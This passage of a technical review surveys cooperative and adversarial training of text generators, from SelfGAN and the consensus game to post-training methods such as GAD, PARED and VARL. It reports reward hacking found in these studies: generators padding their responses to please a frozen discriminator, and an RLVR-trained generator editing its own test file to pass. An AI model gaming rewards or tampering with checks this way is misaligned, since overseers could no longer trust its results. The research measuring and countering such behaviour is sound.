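The paper also uses the search to train the generator, in a system called SelfGAN. The generator and discriminator together search for a summary of each article. The generator then trains on that summary by maximum likelihood, as if a person had written it, and the discriminator trains to distinguish it from the human-written summary. Since the discriminator supplies no reward, the generator needs no noisy policy gradient. But the two networks cooperate only during the search, and the discriminator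 still learns to detect the generator's latest output.

The table shows results for T5-small, the smaller of the two networks in the ColdGAN experiments. A separate discriminator, not used in training or search, estimated how many summaries looked human-written. Three professional English speakers rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and relevance.

| Training and search | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Look human | Accuracy | Relevance |
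|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, beam search | 16.5 | 34.9 | 8.4% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Maximum likelihood, tree search | 16.8 | 35.8 | 11.8% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| ColdGAN, beam search | 16.9 | 36.4 | 9.8% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ColdGAN, tree search | 16.7 | 35.6 | 12.7% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| SelfGAN, beam search | 17.2 | 36.7 | 12.7% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| SelfGAN, tree search | 17.5 | 37.1 | 15.3% | 3.9 | 4.2 |

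Tree search made the maximum likelihood model's summaries look more human but lowered their accuracy rating from 3.9 to 3.4. ColdGAN's rating fell by nearly as much. Using a discriminator that tells human text from machine text carries this risk, because a summary can resemble human writing and still get the facts wrong. SelfGAN largely avoided the drop, though the paper does not establish why.

The gains in BLEU and ROUGE are harder to judge. The ColdGAN paper, from the same group, reported scores of 19.65 on questions and 40.37 on summaries for T5-small trained with maximum likelihood, both better than all the corresponding scores in this table. The cause of the difference is unclear, so scores can be compared within each paper but not between the two. SelfGAN took 26 hours to train on summaries, compared with 2 hours for maximum likelihood.

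### A mediator in place of a discriminator

Three of SeqGAN's four authors took part in a more thorough redesign. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *CoT*, short for Cooperative Training, replaced the discriminator with a mediator, which judges neither origin nor correctness. It is a second language model, and it learns to predict an equal mixture of real and generated text. The program repeats two steps:

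1. Draw equal numbers of real and generated sentences, mix them, and train the mediator on the mixture by maximum likelihood.
2. Have the generator write new sentences, and at each prefix move its next-token distribution towards the mediator's.

An accurate mediator assigns a real sentence about half its true probability when the generator almost never produces it. Moving the generator's distribution towards the mediator's therefore makes the generator produce that sentence more often.

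The two networks can cooperate because of the way errors in the mediator affect the estimated distance between real and generated text. Write M for the mediator's distribution and M\* for the exact mixture of P and Q. Then

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)=\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(M^*\|M)$$

The left-hand side is the estimate. A poor mediator makes it too high, so training the mediator lowers it, as does training the generator. In Goodfellow's game, a poor discriminator makes the estimate of the same divergence too low, so training the discriminator raises it, while training the generator lowers it.

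Lu and colleagues write their objective as a joint maximisation, to contrast with the min-max of a GAN:

$$\max_G\max_M\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log M(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log M(x)]$$

This formula leaves out the entropy of Q, which their actual generator objective includes. Without that term, the generator's best response to a fixed mediator would be to always produce the single most likely sentence under the mediator.

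The method also avoids most of the noise of REINFORCE. At each prefix, it compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, so it needs no reward for a sampled word. The exact gradient has another part, which accounts for how a word changes later prefixes and has to use REINFORCE. The researchers dropped this part, which makes the gradient steadier but no longer exact. They argue that the dropped part points in much the same direction as the rest and report that training works without it.

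Cooperative Training needs no maximum likelihood pretraining of the generator. In Caccia and colleagues' comparison, it matched maximum likelihood on the artificial language but did worse on real text, and its algorithm is more complicated. *Triple-to-Text* (2019), which proposes a rival method, reports that on complicated data the mediator tends to fit the generator's output instead of the mixture of real and generated text. The mediator's task is also no easier than the generator's. It has to learn real text by maximum likelihood while half of its training sentences are generated, so it seems unlikely to improve the generator much beyond what ordinary likelihood training would achieve.

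### Moving part of the way

Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, kept a discriminator of origin but let the generator help to define the target. In round t, the new generator Q_t learns to match

$$q_t(x)\propto Q_{t-1}(x)\,D_t(x)$$

where Q_(t−1) is the previous generator and D_t is a discriminator trained on its output.

The role of the old generator is clearest when training has succeeded. If Q already equals P, an ideal discriminator gives every text a score of ½. A target that depended only on the discriminator would then give equal weight to all texts, including random strings, and training on it would erase what the generator had learned. The researchers therefore write that "discrimination cannot be all you need". Multiplying by Q_(t−1) leaves the successful generator unchanged.

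*Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (2023) makes the broader claim that any further feedback from the discriminator moves a perfect generator away from the optimum. That claim is too strong for policy gradients, because their average update is zero when the discriminator scores every text ½.

In the three-text example, the narrow model generates B 1% of the time. With an ideal discriminator and a generator that matches each target exactly, B's share rises to 3% after one round, 17% after three and 44% after six. Lamprier and colleagues prove that under these ideal conditions the generator converges to the distribution of real text if it initially gives every real text a nonzero probability.

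They also prove that a weaker discriminator is enough for the target to improve on the old generator. If log D averages at least log η on real text and log(1 − D) averages at least log η on generated text, for some η above ½, then the target's forward KL from real text is lower than the old generator's by at least log(η/(1 − η)). With η at 0.6, for example, the reduction is at least 0.405. No discriminator can meet this condition once the generator is close to perfect, because real and generated text are then too alike.

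This method weights each sentence by the discriminator's score, D. MaliGAN used D/(1 − D), which amounts to jumping to real text in one step and is riskier if the discriminator is overconfident. If the discriminator scores one sentence 0.999 and another 0.5, MaliGAN gives the first 999 times the weight of the second, while this method gives it about twice the weight.

The program cannot sample from the target directly, so it uses importance sampling, as ColdGANs did, and draws from the generator or from a mixture that favours better text. Dividing by the total weight of the batch then adjusts the size of the update automatically. Without this division, or a carefully tuned schedule for the learning rate, training diverged:

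| Training of T5-small | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 16.5 | 34.9 |
| Text GAN, no schedule | 9.4 | 19.9 |
| Text GAN, tuned schedule | 16.2 | 34.3 |
| SelfGAN | 17.2 | 36.7 |
| Cooperative, ordinary samples | 16.5 | 34.9 |
| Cooperative, nucleus samples | 17.5 | 37.0 |
| Cooperative, tree search | 18.0 | 37.1 |

On all six measures in the paper, the cooperative method with ordinary samples scored exactly the same as the maximum-likelihood model it started from. The new target therefore kept training stable but did not improve the scores by itself. Scores improved only when nucleus sampling or tree search supplied better text to learn from.

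A larger network helped much more. With T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters instead of 60 million, the method's ROUGE-L score on summaries rose to 43.8. The paper gives no maximum likelihood score for that network, so it is unclear whether cooperation still helped at that size.

### The same payoff for both players

*Cooperative image captioning* (2019) describes a simple game in which two networks have a shared reward. One network describes an image, and the other uses the description to find that image among several. Both succeed if the second network finds it. In the training methods above, the networks share a target but have no shared reward.

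*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied a common payoff to a single language model that gives conflicting answers. A user can ask a model to answer a question or to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and the model may reject the same answer it rated most likely when generating. The paper treated these two uses of the model as two players, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator judges whether an answer is correct, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

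For each question, the game uses a fixed list of candidate answers:

1. A fair coin determines a label, "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks an answer from the list.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label.
4. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If g(y|v) is the probability that the generator picks answer y for label v, and d(v|y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v for answer y, the average payoff to each player is

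$$u=\frac12\sum_{v}\sum_{y}g(y\mid v)\,d(v\mid y)$$

The paper's example is the question of which city Barack Obama was born in. With Honolulu and Nairobi as the candidates, the players could settle on any of these strategies:

| Strategy | Answer for "correct" | Answer for "incorrect" | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True convention | Honolulu | Nairobi | 1 |
| Swapped convention | Nairobi | Honolulu | 1 |
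| Uninformative | Either city, at random | Either city, at random | ½ |

In both conventions, the discriminator can always recover the label from the answer. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. The payoff depends only on whether the players agree, not on where Obama was born. In the uninformative case, the answer reveals nothing about the coin, so any guess is right half the time. This is also an equilibrium if the discriminator guesses at random.

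The outcome would be very different if the rules paid the generator for wrong guesses, as a text GAN does in effect. Suppose the generator says "Honolulu" with probability a when the label is "correct" and with probability b when it is "incorrect". The best possible discriminator is then right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|a-b|$$

If the generator shares the discriminator's payoff, it makes a and b as different as possible, and both players get 1. If it gains from wrong guesses instead, it makes a and b equal, which lowers the discriminator's payoff to ½. The discriminator can always get ½ by guessing at random, so ½ is the equilibrium value of the adversarial version.

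In a text GAN, it is a sign of success when the discriminator can do no better than guess. The same result in question answering would mean that the answers carry no information about which one is correct. Adversarial and cooperative payoffs suit different aims, so the success of one does not refute the other.

Separate groups moved from using discriminators as opponents to using them as partners, and did so for separate reasons. SelfGAN and the methods of Lu's and Lamprier's groups grew directly out of text GANs, but Jacob and colleagues cite none of that work. They trace the consensus game to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver have to agree on what each signal means, and to programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. Their closest link to text GANs is personal, since Jacob had co-written a 2016 paper on mode collapse with four of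 the researchers who later built MaliGAN.

### Choosing between conventions

The common payoff is the same under the true convention and the swapped one, so Jacob and colleagues use the language model's initial probabilities as a guide. They first correct these for bias. A model that calls almost everything correct might give "correct" a probability of 0.9 for Honolulu and 0.7 for Nairobi. The program divides each answer's probability of "correct" by the total for that label over all candidates, does the same for "incorrect", and rescales each answer's two values to sum to 1. If these are the only two candidates, Honolulu then has a probability of 0.69 of being correct and Nairobi 0.37. The program corrects the generator's probabilities in a similar way, by comparing how likely the model is to write an answer after "Answer:" and after "Incorrect Answer:".

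Each player then pays a penalty for moving away from its corrected initial strategy, g₁ or d₁:

$$u_G=u-\lambda_G\,\mathrm{KL}(g\|g_1)\qquad\qquad u_D=u-\lambda_D\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d_1)$$

The generator has a penalty for each label, and the discriminator has one for each answer. Larger values of λ keep the players closer to their initial policies.

Suppose that both players initially favour the true convention with a probability of 0.8, and λ is 0.1, as in the experiments. If they commit fully to the true convention, each player incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.8), or 0.02, which leaves a payoff of 0.98. If they commit fully to the swapped convention, the penalty is 0.1 × log(1/0.2), or 0.16, which leaves 0.84. The penalty therefore makes the true convention better for both players.

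The penalties don't always rule out the swapped convention. If both players had settled on it, a player that switched alone would reduce its penalties by 0.14 but lose nearly all the payoff from agreement. In this example, a slightly softened version of the swapped convention remains an equilibrium until λ rises above about 0.11. At smaller values, the players avoid it because they start near the true convention.

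To find an equilibrium, the program plays the game with itself for 5,000 rounds. Each player keeps a running average of how strongly the other has connected each answer with each label. It then gives more probability to the choices that would have produced the most agreement on average, while staying near its initial strategy. The language model's parameters never change. With four candidate answers, the 5,000 rounds take about a fifth of a second. After the last round, the program picks the answer that the generator or the discriminator rates most likely to be correct.

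The game turns moderate initial preferences into near-certain agreement, whether or not they are right. When the players disagree at first, the more confident one tends to win. If the generator starts with a probability of 0.4 on the true convention and the discriminator with 0.8, both end up above 0.98 under the paper's settings. If the generator starts at 0.6 and the discriminator at 0.2, they agree just as firmly on the swapped convention, and Nairobi becomes the answer.

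Jacob and colleagues also cite a guarantee that each player's average strategy stays within a KL divergence of about 1/λ from its initial strategy. With λ at 0.1, the limit is 10, which would allow the average strategy to put all its probability on an answer that initially had a probability of 1 in 22,000. The guarantee therefore rules out very little for a question with four choices.

### Results and failures

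The researchers tested the method on the LLaMA language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the larger model answered correctly. "Generator" picks the answer with the highest probability, "corrected generator" applies the bias correction without playing the game, and "discriminator" uses only the model's corrected judgments.

| Test | Generator | Corrected generator | Discriminator | After the game |
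|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On the first five tests, the game scored higher than both the generator and the discriminator, even where one was much weaker than the other. On ARC-Challenge it raised the score from 51.9 to 61.4, but the bias correction accounts for 7.4 of those 9.5 points. On MMLU the correction did not improve the generator's score, and the whole 3.4-point gain came from the game.

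The correction also explains most of the paper's comparison with larger models. On ARC-Challenge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.3 after the game, above the published scores of 56.0 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and 53.0 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The corrected generator alone scored 56.5.

The game's clearest failure was on HHH, a set of 200 questions about which reply is more helpful, honest and harmless. The discriminator alone scored 69.2, but the score fell to 61.1 after the game because agreement with a poorer generator pulled it down. Jacob and colleagues raised the score to 70.6 by setting λ to 0.01 for the generator and 1.0 for the discriminator. These settings keep the discriminator close to its initial judgments and let the generator move toward them. Choosing them in advance would require knowing which of the two is more reliable.

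The method did little for answers that the model had to write itself. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 with the game's generator and 38.6 with its discriminator, compared with 39.1 for the initial discriminator. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 20 worked solutions for each problem. Taking the most common final answer gave 22.5% accuracy, and weighting the solutions by the game's discriminator gave 23.0%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting them by the game's generator also gave 22.5%.

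## Adversarial training returns in language-model post-training (2024–2026)

The consensus game left the language model's parameters unchanged. From late 2025, several groups again trained generators against a discriminator, now in post-training. In this stage, developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and solve problems. The groups could build on existing methods because post-training already used a second network to score the generator's output.

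### The reward model, a discriminator that stops learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each response y a score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

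A lead of 2 points means that people should prefer the first response 88% of the time. The generator then learns by policy gradient to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{\text{ref}})$$

where Q_ref is a reference model, typically the generator as it was before this stage. The KL penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model, and β sets its strength.

A reward model is a discriminator that judges which response people prefer, regardless of who wrote it. Developers usually train it once and then freeze it. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, point out that this can lead to reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. Keeping the reward model up to date would require people to compare the generator's latest responses. A discriminator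 that judges whether the generator wrote a text is much easier to retrain, because the training program can label the texts automatically.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be nearly optimal. In 2016 Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which gets the reward from a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its score becomes the agent's reward. SeqGAN, from the same year, uses much the same idea with words as the actions.

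*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes two steps towards using this idea on large language models, both from 2024. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to imitation by maximum likelihood. Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator on a language model's outputs, but they kept it fixed, used it only to pick the best of several samples, and left the adversarial loop to later work.

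It is fair to ask why anyone would want an adversary when likelihood had worked so well. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give an answer that starts from the RLHF objective. For a question q and an answer a, the best policy under that objective is

$$Q(a\mid q)\propto Q_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

They then look for the reward that makes this policy give expert answers the highest likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is

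$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\nabla r]\Big)$$

Training therefore raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of generated ones, as would training a discriminator to tell the two apart. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had found the same difference between averages in the likelihood gradient of a softmax over whole texts. On this derivation, training with an adversary is an indirect way of maximising likelihood.

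The indirect way is useful for models that reason before they answer. Such a model first writes a chain of thought z, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could lead to it:

$$Q(a\mid q)=\sum_z Q(z,a\mid q)$$

No program can compute this sum, and expert demonstrations often contain only the answer, so the exact likelihood that had made adversarial training unnecessary for text is unavailable. A discriminator can score the answer without the reasoning chain.

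### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Outsiders can usually see a commercial teacher's text but not its probabilities, so they normally fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses by maximum likelihood. In November 2025, Chi's group at Microsoft Research proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) as an alternative.

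The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that gives each response a single score D. It judges origin only, by learning to score the teacher's response y_T above the student's response y_S to the same prompt:

$$\max_G\min_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big)\big]$$

This is the usual loss for an RLHF reward model, with the teacher's response always treated as the preferred one. In practice the student maximises a simpler objective than the formula gives, the average of D(y_S). The two networks' objectives still conflict, but the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

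The loss also determines what an ideal discriminator would teach. Write P for the teacher's distribution and Q for the student's. If someone shuffles one response from each, the log-odds that y₁ is the teacher's are

$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{Q(y_1)}-\log\frac{P(y_2)}{Q(y_2)}$$

The ideal score is therefore log(P(y)/Q(y)) plus a constant. Its average over the student's own responses is −KL(Q‖P), up to a constant, so an ideal GAD student minimises reverse KL. Huszár wanted this objective in 2015 for models whose output people will read, and it favours the narrow model in the three-text example.

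A small experiment in the paper is consistent with this. The teacher was a distribution with several clusters over ten possible outputs, and the student was a single bell curve. Likelihood training spread the student over all the outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on some of them. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage for distillation.

Training runs as follows:

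1. For one epoch, fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses by maximum likelihood, and train the discriminator to tell the two models' responses apart.
2. Have the student write eight responses to each prompt, and score them with the discriminator.
3. Update the student by policy gradient.
4. Update the discriminator on eight pairs, each made of the teacher's response and one of the student's. Go back to step 2, for two more epochs.

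Step 3 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method in post-training. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The update for response i is A_i times the gradient of its log-probability, apart from a limit on step size and a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Four scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would hardly change SeqGAN's generator, but GRPO rescales them to −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. MaliGAN and LeakGAN had rescaled scores within a batch for the same reason. Every response in a GRPO group answers the same prompt, so a mediocre response does not get a high A_i just because its prompt is easy.

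The researchers collected responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They trained five students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored their answers against reference answers it had written itself. The table shows results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, on 500 unseen LMSYS prompts and 500 instructions from another dataset, Dolly. Lengths are in tokens.

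| Model | LMSYS score | Length | Dolly score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Ordinary distillation | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |

These differences matter more than their size suggests because the scores span a narrow range. Before distillation, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 on LMSYS, six points below the teacher. GAD beat ordinary distillation there by 0.5 to 1.6 points for all five students. On Dolly, ordinary distillation made all three Qwen students slightly worse, while GAD improved them. Human annotators compared GAD's responses with those of the earlier models, and in almost every comparison GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30%.

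The student's win over its teacher is odd because a perfect imitation would only have tied. Length may partly explain it. GAD's responses were a third longer than the teacher's on LMSYS and three-quarters longer on Dolly, and the researchers had told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail. A good discriminator should detect such a difference, so the student had evidently not converged on the teacher's distribution.

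The choice of checkpoint may also have raised the student's score. The researchers saved the student every 50 steps and kept the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length, so they used the same judge to select the student and to grade it. This matters more for the comparison with GPT-5-Chat, which had no checkpoints to choose from, than for the comparison with ordinary distillation, where they applied the same rule. I would not put much weight on the student's lead of 0.4 over the teacher.

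As with SeqGAN, the two networks had to be evenly matched. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without its own warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary distillation. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter student's discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Frozen or retrained

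Chi and colleagues also tested a discriminator that stops learning. After the student's warm-up, they froze the student, trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student began to write extremely long responses, up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

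Even a perfect frozen discriminator would cause trouble here. Suppose that its score is exactly log P(y)/Q₀(y), where Q₀ is the student at the moment of freezing, and that Q₀ is also the reference model. By the formula for the best policy, the student then moves towards

$$Q(y)\propto Q_0(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, this is exactly the teacher's distribution. With β at 0.001, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the ratio is raised to the power of 1,000, so a response that the teacher writes 1% more often than the student has its weight multiplied by about 21,000. Retraining the discriminator prevents this overshoot, because the ratio falls as soon as the student writes such responses more often. A real discriminator also makes errors, especially on texts unlike its training data, and freezing it leaves those errors uncorrected.

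Wiliński and colleagues studied a similar failure with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Their system, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: its length, five topic proportions, and a language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, and it judges whether a response comes from the demonstrations or from the generator. Despite the paper's title, language models wrote the demonstrations. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote them for adults or for children. The generator's reward is log D, as in Goodfellow's modified objective, so the two compete but the game is not exactly zero-sum.

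In the frozen version, the discriminator had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. The average length of the generator's responses rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the demonstration above the generated response in only 7.6% of pairs. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the demonstration scored higher in 54% of pairs, close to chance.

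They then removed length from the eight features and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained generator's response to the original Qwen2.5-3B's, excluding ties.

| Features and starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| With length, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
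| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Retraining the discriminator made a very large difference in one case, but almost none once the shortcut was removed. It seems to matter mainly when the discriminator has a flaw that the generator can exploit. Removing the flaw by hand worked about as well, but someone has to find it first, which is much harder when the discriminator reads whole texts. Retraining also doesn't fully solve the problem, since GAD's student still became wordier than its teacher.

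PARED's gains are not all due to better imitation. In the runs that started from fine-tuned models, the generator's features moved further from those of the demonstrations. On a second model, Gemma 3-4B, directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings after fine-tuning gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

### A verifier and a discriminator together

For some tasks a program can check the output, for example by running a set of tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays the generator 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. This says nothing about how the generator should reach a passing output. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore added a discriminator of origin. Their method, VARL, was the work of a group at MIT and appeared in July 2026. Its reward is a product:

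$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

D is the probability that the output came from a demonstration rather than the generator, and φ selects the part of the output that the discriminator reads. A small repair that passes the tests and scores 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6. A complete rewrite that passes but scores 0.1 earns 0.1, and a convincing repair that fails earns nothing. The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing outputs, so a high reward requires both to be high.

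The score must not be negative. Had the researchers used the log-odds log D/(1 − D), a correct repair with D at 0.3 would earn −0.85, less than a repair that fails. D itself is always between 0 and 1. With an ideal discriminator, its average over the generator's outputs is

$$\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{P(z)+Q(z)}$$

where z = φ(y), and P and Q are the distributions of demonstrations and of passing outputs. The sum, known as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, is zero when they match. Damani and colleagues say that VARL minimises it. Strictly, the program holds the discriminator fixed during each generator update, so the update follows the gradient derived above for SeqGAN, which used the same reward. Both objectives favour the broad model in the three-text example (the divergence is 0.22 for the broad model and 0.63 for the narrow one), unlike GAD's reverse KL. In the ideal case,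 at least, VARL puts less pressure on the generator to narrow its output.

The generator learns by GRPO with groups of eight. Several measures keep the discriminator useful:

- It trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- It sees only generated outputs that pass the verifier, so it cannot succeed just by spotting wrong answers.
- Half of its generated examples come from a buffer of recent outputs and half from a random sample of all past ones, so that the generator cannot return to an old trick after the discriminator has forgotten it.
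- It stops updating while its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or more.

The first test was repairing Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. RLVR reached a similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite being prompted not to. In one example, the faulty program stored the result of Python's sort method, which returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. VARL's generator fixed only those two faults, while the model trained with RLVR wrote a new function that was also wrong. Training on the discriminator's score alone gave small edits but no gain in accuracy, evidently because the discriminator had learned what human repairs look like but not whether a repair works.

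The second test was writing stories, where the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, a different and stronger model. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but 30% of its stories were overwritten and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. For this task, φ was a language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When the discriminator was given the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short.

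The third test used a deliberately flawed verifier. The generator had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it returned both its solution and the file that tested the solution, so it could pass by editing the test. With RLVR, the generator soon did this almost every time. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to that of a generator trained with a tamper-proof verifier, and its generator cheated only 1% of the time. Cheating under VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the generator's work.

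A KL penalty did not have this effect. Even with β as high as 0.01, the model trained with RLVR still cheated more than 96% of the time. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty being applied token by token, but the penalty may simply have been too small. One in ten of the demonstrations contained cheating. If the starting model cheats at that rate, a generator that always cheats has a KL divergence from it of only log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.01, the penalty is then about 0.023, compared with a reward of 1.

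If VARL's generator had matched the demonstrations exactly, it would have cheated in 10% of its answers, ten times as often as it did. Policy gradients tend to drop rare behaviour, which may have helped here. The result is encouraging for anyone with mostly honest demonstrations, but Damani and colleagues rightly say that it does not mean VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

### When a draw pays both players

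Cai and colleagues' system, RARO, works without a verifier. One language model plays both roles. As the generator, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reads that answer next to an expert's, reasons again, and names the expert's answer or declares a tie. In the maths experiments, the payoffs were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic receives | Generator receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
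| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

The tie option lets both players gain together. Without it, the game would be constant-sum, which is strategically the same as zero-sum. Picking a side improves the critic's expected reward only if it is more than 55% sure, and after about 150 steps it declared a tie around 70% of the time. Removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 41.3% to 38.6%. However, the players can also end up in permanent ties. This happened when the researchers stopped the critic from reasoning first, and also when they removed its buffer of old answers.

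The critic judges whether an answer came from the expert or the generator, but for maths this comes close to judging correctness. A problem usually has one right answer, so a right answer from the generator looks just like the expert's, while a critic that can recognise wrong answers can identify them as the generator's. RARO reached 57.5% on the maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2% for RLVR. Using the critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 generated answers per problem raised RARO's accuracy to 68.4%. In poetry, where identifying a poem's origin can differ from judging its quality, a GPT-5 judge preferred RARO's poem to the human original 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning, but the rewards oscillated during training.

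In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a discriminator that marks each slice of a mathematical argument, up to about 320 tokens long, as sound or unsound. The generator's reward is the share of slices marked sound, plus 1 if the final answer is right. The discriminator gets one reward for telling generated slices from reference ones, and another, with half the weight, when its marks agree with the correctness of the final answer. These rewards conflict when a generated slice belongs to a correct solution, because the first favours a low mark and the second a high one. The second reward also partly aligns the discriminator's objective with the generator's, so the game is not zero-sum.

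On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 61.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 56.3%, and using the same discriminator without training it further raised it to 58.6%. Training the discriminator further therefore added 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, though the researchers averaged over many runs.

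In another version, the discriminator learned to recognise the reasoning style of Google's Gemini. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% of the time afterwards. The method can therefore still train a generator to imitate a given kind of text, which was the original purpose of text GANs.

### What had changed since SeqGAN

The newer systems keep SeqGAN's basic loop but start with very different networks. SeqGAN's generator had been trained only on a single small collection of poems, speeches or folk tunes, and its discriminator started from random weights. The newer systems mostly start both from a language model already trained on a large part of the web. The generator's first samples are then good enough to earn informative rewards, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found to be essential, and the discriminator can detect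 more than short runs of words.

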